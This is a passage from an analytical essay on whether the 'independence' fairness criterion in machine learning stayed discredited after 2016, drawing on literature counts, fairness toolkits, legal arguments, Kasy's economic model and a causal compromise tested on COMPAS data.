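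However, independence may have come first in testing after all, outside the journals. Turnbull in 1951, Jensen in 1980 and NCME in 2019 were all answering people who took a gap in scores as a sign of an unfair test. If that was the common view among the public, then testers were attacking the most familiar idea of fairness, much as Dwork's group did in 2012, and the order of the two histories differs less than the publication dates suggest. This possibility weakens the comparison for both sides, but it also gives some support to the idea that independence is simply what most people think of first.

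The testers also had interests at stake. ETS published both Turnbull's and Cleary's work, and Cole's paper came from the American College Testing Program, which ran the rival ACT. Groups differed in their average scores on such tests, so the organisations' main products would have failed a rule of equal averages, whereas the SAT largely passed under Cleary's definition. Cole was much more critical of existing practice, but still assured readers that equal opportunity "does not eliminate or de-emphasize the use of tests". These interests don't make the testers' objections to independence wrong, but they make their agreement less impressive than it would be among people with nothing to lose. Outside the profession, the Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969, and in 1974 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, demanded one wherever tests had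 not been corrected for cultural bias.

Politics may have mattered too. By the 1980s, opponents of group-based policies were calling them "preferential treatment" and "reverse discrimination", so a criterion that Cole had classed with quotas would have been hard to defend, whatever its merits. Computer scientists who did early work on fairness in Italy and the Netherlands did not face the same pressure.

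The two fields also had different data and habits. Testers had judged tests by how well they predicted outcomes since long before 1966, so their first formal definition of bias was, unsurprisingly, about prediction. Colleges kept records of their students' grades, and most testers accepted them as a fair measure of success, so the argument from biased labels had little force in this field. Thorndike warned in 1971 that earlier work had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" measure of success. But Thorndike's own rule depends on the same measure, because it counts how many people in each group would succeed.

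## Whether independence stayed discredited after 2016

The explanations considered so far imply different things about the years after 2016. If early criticism gave independence a lasting bad reputation, researchers should have kept avoiding it, or at least apologising for it, even after critics found similar faults in separation and sufficiency. If people use it out of habit, it should appear mainly in software and in comparisons with older methods. If researchers had good reasons for it, people should still be defending it by pointing to biased labels or to the law. If its main defect is that it rules out a perfect predictor, that objection should outlast the others.

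### How often researchers use it

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys 341 publications on making classifiers fairer. Of these, 136 measured independence by the difference between groups' selection rates, 91 measured equal opportunity and 51 measured equalized odds. Some may have used both of the last two, which compare error rates, so between 91 and 142 used at least one of them. By this count, independence was still about as widely used as the error-rate measures, its main rivals, six years after Hardt and his co-authors criticized it.

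But the survey pools papers from different years, and there were few alternatives to independence in the early years. Two later counts mostly avoid this problem. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) searched three databases for papers with titles about machine learning, prediction and fairness or bias, published between January 2023 and early March 2024. It kept the 21 that measured a model's fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) searched one database for computer science papers that mentioned "software" and "fairness", and included 95. It dates the first studies explicitly about software fairness to around 2017.

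Both reviews list the papers that used each measure, so one can count how many used at least one measure of a given kind.

| Kind of measure | Barr and colleagues (21 papers) | Nepomuceno and Petrillo (95 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 10 | 26 |
| Separation, or part of it | 16 | 28 |
| Both of the above | 8 | 22 |
| Sufficiency, or part of it | 6 | Not listed |

(The table by Barr and colleagues gives three papers for predictive parity but lists four. The figure above uses the list.)

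Small differences mean nothing in a sample of only 21 papers, and a search for "software" misses many papers by statisticians and machine-learning researchers. Neither review tracks the measures year by year, so they can't show whether the use of independence is rising or falling. But it is clearly still in use, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers had learned to avoid it.

Most of the papers that measured independence also measured error rates, so the researchers had not really chosen between the two. Reporting a measure is also a weaker commitment than designing a system to satisfy it. The high counts therefore show that researchers still consider independence worth checking, but not that they think a fair system must satisfy it.

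Sufficiency is much rarer. Barr and colleagues point out that the popular measures are easy to calculate from a table of correct and incorrect predictions, but so is predictive value, so convenience can't fully explain the difference. Plečko and Bareinboim prove a theorem in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that suggests a better explanation: a score satisfies sufficiency if it equals the true chance of the outcome given everything the model uses, including the protected attribute. Since good prediction already tends to provide sufficiency, people who develop methods for correcting unfair models have less reason to aim at it. The low count is therefore weak evidence that they think badly of sufficiency.

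### What the software measures

Researchers often calculate fairness measures with ready-made software. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced IBM's toolkit, reported results on four measures. Two of them, the difference and the ratio of selection rates, measure departures from independence. The other two are the gap in true positive rates and the "average odds difference", which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates.

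Those are the same four group measures that Nepomuceno and Petrillo found in use seven years later. One of them, the average odds difference, is a rather poor measure of separation. If a system's true positive rate is 10 points lower for one group and its false positive rate is 10 points higher, the average odds difference is zero, even though separation requires both rates to be equal across groups. Of the 95 studies, 26 used this measure or something close to it, probably partly because the toolkit includes it.

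Old methods have lasted too. The 95 studies mentioned "reweighing" 13 times, more than any other technique. Kamiran and Calders proposed it in 2011, alongside relabelling, to make group membership and outcome unrelated in the training data. The census income records were still the most common dataset, with 48 uses.

This looks like path dependence, but it doesn't favour independence over separation, because the toolkit made both easy to measure and inertia now sustains both. Watkins and Chen found that six of seven tools suggested an 80% threshold. That is better evidence that independence has a special advantage, since the threshold came from a rule about selection rates.

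### How recent work describes it

Recent surveys are mostly neutral about independence, and some are favourable. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) lists it with equal opportunity and equalized odds among the common group measures, and notes that an employer could use it to increase the number of women selected. *Reranking individuals* (2024) reports results for independence and equal opportunity because both are in common use, and does not separately justify including independence.

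The 2022 survey of 341 publications found independence in 40% of them, although Hardt had said in 2016 that any paper adopting it as a general measure of fairness was fundamentally flawed, and Hedden had described it as "widely rejected" in 2021. Hedden's description and the surveys may both be accurate, because Hedden was writing as a philosopher about what fairness requires, whereas the surveys describe what computer scientists measure.

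Some of the old criticism persists. *BiasGuard* (2025) prefers equalized odds partly because a measure that considers only outcome proportions "could mislead by promoting uniform denials". A bank that refuses everybody satisfies independence, but it also satisfies equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates are zero in every group. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer one to the other. *BiasGuard* supports it by citing the paper that introduced equalized odds, although that paper's two main objections to independence were different. The timing explanation predicts this kind of mistake, in which an author counts a shared fault against independence alone.

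*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Antonio Ferrara's doctoral thesis, submitted in June 2026, gives a more mixed picture. Its background chapter defines independence, separation and sufficiency without ranking them. Ferrara warns that independence can flag a gap that a legitimate factor such as education explains, and so force a correction that makes the system less useful. Ferrara adds that a model can satisfy independence while favouring a group on one characteristic and penalising it on another, if the two effects cancel out. But Ferrara names both independence and equal opportunity in one of the thesis's main complaints, which is that fairness is reduced to a single number without allowing for chance variation in small groups.

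The cancelling problem also affects separation. A lender could favour women on one characteristic and penalise them on another, and still satisfy separation if it approved women and men at the same rate, both among applicants who would repay and among those who wouldn't.

These are only a few works, and nobody seems to have counted how often authors criticise each criterion. The works suggest that independence kept a slightly worse reputation than separation for some faults that both share, but its reputation was not bad enough to stop people using it.

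### The perfect predictor as a warning sign

Some researchers have gone further and defended independence. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) used the best-known objection to independence as an argument for it. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if not, as with independence. As the hiring example with biased records showed, a perfect predictor can repeat past managers' prejudice and still satisfy a bias-preserving measure.

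They applied this test to 20 measures from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias preserving, including equalized odds and calibration. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without the protected attribute. Independence is bias transforming, as are individual fairness and most of the causal measures.

They object to how equalized odds uses the label. An employer who compared people with the same salary or length of service would have to explain why that was the right factor. Someone who uses equalized odds compares people with the same label, often without defending that choice.

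Wachter and colleagues argue that this fits European law poorly. They read EU non-discrimination law as seeking "substantive" equality, which means removing the effects of past disadvantage as well as treating people alike. Some of the tests that European courts use to detect indirect discrimination match independence, although the courts don't require exact equality. A disparity between groups can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. A firm that uses a bias-preserving measure where there is a history of inequality may therefore give a claimant the initial evidence of discrimination, and would then have to justify the disparity.

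They prefer conditional demographic disparity to raw independence as the usual solution. This measure, which they had proposed in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), compares a group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people rejected, among people who are alike on a factor that might justify a difference.

In the earlier university example, where most women applied to the more selective course, women were 30% of those accepted but 59% of those rejected. Within each course, however, women were the same share of accepted and rejected applicants, 20% in the less selective course and 80% in the more selective one, so the disparity disappears once the comparison takes account of the course. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders had reached much the same result by a different calculation in 2011, so this part of the defence revives an idea the field already had before equalized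 odds.

There is also a practical argument for independence. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it might have to lend to some applicants at random to check equalized odds on its actual decisions.

The definition of "bias transforming" is broader than the term suggests. A rule that required a company to hire nine men for every woman would count, because a perfect predictor wouldn't always satisfy it. Wachter and colleagues admit that the category is defined negatively and that its members aren't automatically suitable. They also warn that enforcing independence in lending could lead banks to lend to people who can't repay, and so push more members of disadvantaged groups into bankruptcy.

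Their legal conclusion is also open to dispute. They offer developers a four-question checklist that recommends a bias-transforming measure where the law aims at substantive equality. But *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law: Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree* (2023) finds that the law gives no explicit rules for systems to uphold. If so, European law gives people a reason to examine differences in outcomes, as American law does, but doesn't determine which formula they should use.

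### Whose interests the measures serve

Kasy (2024), an economist, makes a related argument that does not rely on any country's law. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* argues that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of whoever makes the decision. Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to be most profitable. Its algorithm predicts that one Black employee is likely to have children and that another is likely to have to care for elderly relatives, so the company promotes neither. Under most definitions, this would be fair if the predictions were accurate.

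In Kasy's model, an employer gains M from hiring someone and pays a wage w, so it wants to hire everyone whose expected M is above w. Separation and sufficiency both allow differences between groups if differences in M can justify them. Kasy treats independence as one of the exceptions, because its definition doesn't include M.

Kasy also proves that an employer close to maximum profit must be close to satisfying separation and sufficiency. Let M be 1 for qualified people and 0 for everyone else, and let R be the average profit per applicant that the employer loses through its mistakes. For people with the same value of M, the gap between groups a and b in their chance of being hired is at most

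R / min(w, 1 − w) × [1 / P(A = a, M = m) + 1 / P(A = b, M = m)]

Suppose that w is 0.5 and the company makes two mistakes across the two groups of 100, which have 60 and 40 qualified people. The formula then limits the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates to about 8 percentage points each. The gap in overall hiring rates would still be between 18 and 22 points, and higher profits would not remove it.

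But the guarantee is weak for realistic predictors. If the company made 20 mistakes, which is still 90% accuracy, the same formula would allow a gap of 83 points. On the credit data that Hardt and his co-authors used, equalized odds cost the lender about a fifth of its maximum profit, so a lender that cared only about profit wouldn't have chosen it. Kasy acknowledges that poor measurements, unrepresentative data and small samples can all separate profit from fairness. The claim that these criteria encode profit is therefore convincing for perfect prediction, but less so for the cases in which people argue about error rates.

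Kasy doesn't recommend independence as the goal either, and would rather judge an algorithm by its effect on people's welfare, with more weight on those who are worse off. Independence lies somewhere between this approach and the other criteria. It doesn't account for inequality within each group, and treating groups equally can still leave them unequal. For example, if one group starts out poorer, it may still be poorer after both groups get the same number of jobs.

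### A compromise based on causes

Plečko and Bareinboim tried in 2024 to reduce the conflict between independence and sufficiency by asking how a protected attribute comes to be related to a prediction. They distinguish three pathways, which they illustrate with COMPAS:

- a direct effect of race on the score;
- an indirect effect through things that race may influence, such as a person's criminal record;
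- a "spurious" association through things that race doesn't cause, such as age and sex.

Society or a court then decides which pathways count as a "business necessity", a term from disparate impact law. A pathway that isn't necessary should have no effect on the prediction, which is the idea behind independence. A necessary pathway should have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome, which is the idea behind sufficiency. Allowing no pathways leads to independence, allowing all of them leads to sufficiency, and allowing some leads to a compromise between the two.

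They tested this on the Broward County data by supposing that a court allowed only differences due to age and sex. The table shows how many percentage points each pathway added to the rate for non-white defendants compared with white defendants. The totals are sums of the three effects.

| Pathway | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
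| Through juvenile record, prior offences and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 | 2.3 |

Northpointe's predictions failed on the first two pathways. They passed on the third because they didn't differ significantly from actual reoffending. The corrected predictions passed on all three but were less well calibrated than Northpointe's.

Plečko and Bareinboim then tried other choices of permitted pathways. Predictions were closest to independence when no pathways were allowed. Allowing both the indirect and the spurious pathways brought them closest to sufficiency and made them more accurate. So independence and sufficiency still conflict, but people can argue about whether it is fair to consider a prior arrest, which is easier to discuss than a choice between two formulas.

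The method needs a causal model that people may not agree on, and it assumes that the model includes every important common cause. It also relies on recorded outcomes wherever a pathway is allowed, so any bias in arrests carries over. Few researchers have adopted causal measures of any kind. Barr and colleagues found none in their 21 papers, and Nepomuceno and Petrillo found counterfactual fairness in only two of their 95.

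### The reply from those who prefer accuracy

People who prefer calibration or accurate prediction can accept that biased labels are a serious problem and still reject independence as the remedy. Their best reply is to replace the bad label. In a well-known case that Kasy also discusses, an American healthcare algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it predicted the cost of their care. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less. An algorithm that predicted illness directly would avoid this error. Independence might not, because offering extra care to the same share of each group would still leave some Black patients without the help they need if Black patients are sicker on average.

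Corbett-Davies and Goel object that equalising rates can leave both groups worse off. Their objection also applies here, and Wachter and colleagues concede part of it when they warn about unaffordable loans.

However, a better label isn't always available. A hospital can measure illness, but a court has no record of crimes the police never discovered. The case for independence is strongest where the label can't be replaced and there is reason to believe the groups are more alike than their records suggest.

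People still object that independence forbids a perfect predictor, as the defects explanation predicts, and both sides now accept the mathematics. Wachter and her co-authors see the same property as an advantage because they distrust the labels, as the labels explanation predicts. Neither argument depends on which criterion came first. Timing is more useful for explaining smaller errors, such as the one in *BiasGuard*, and habit is more useful for explaining why so many papers report the same four measures.
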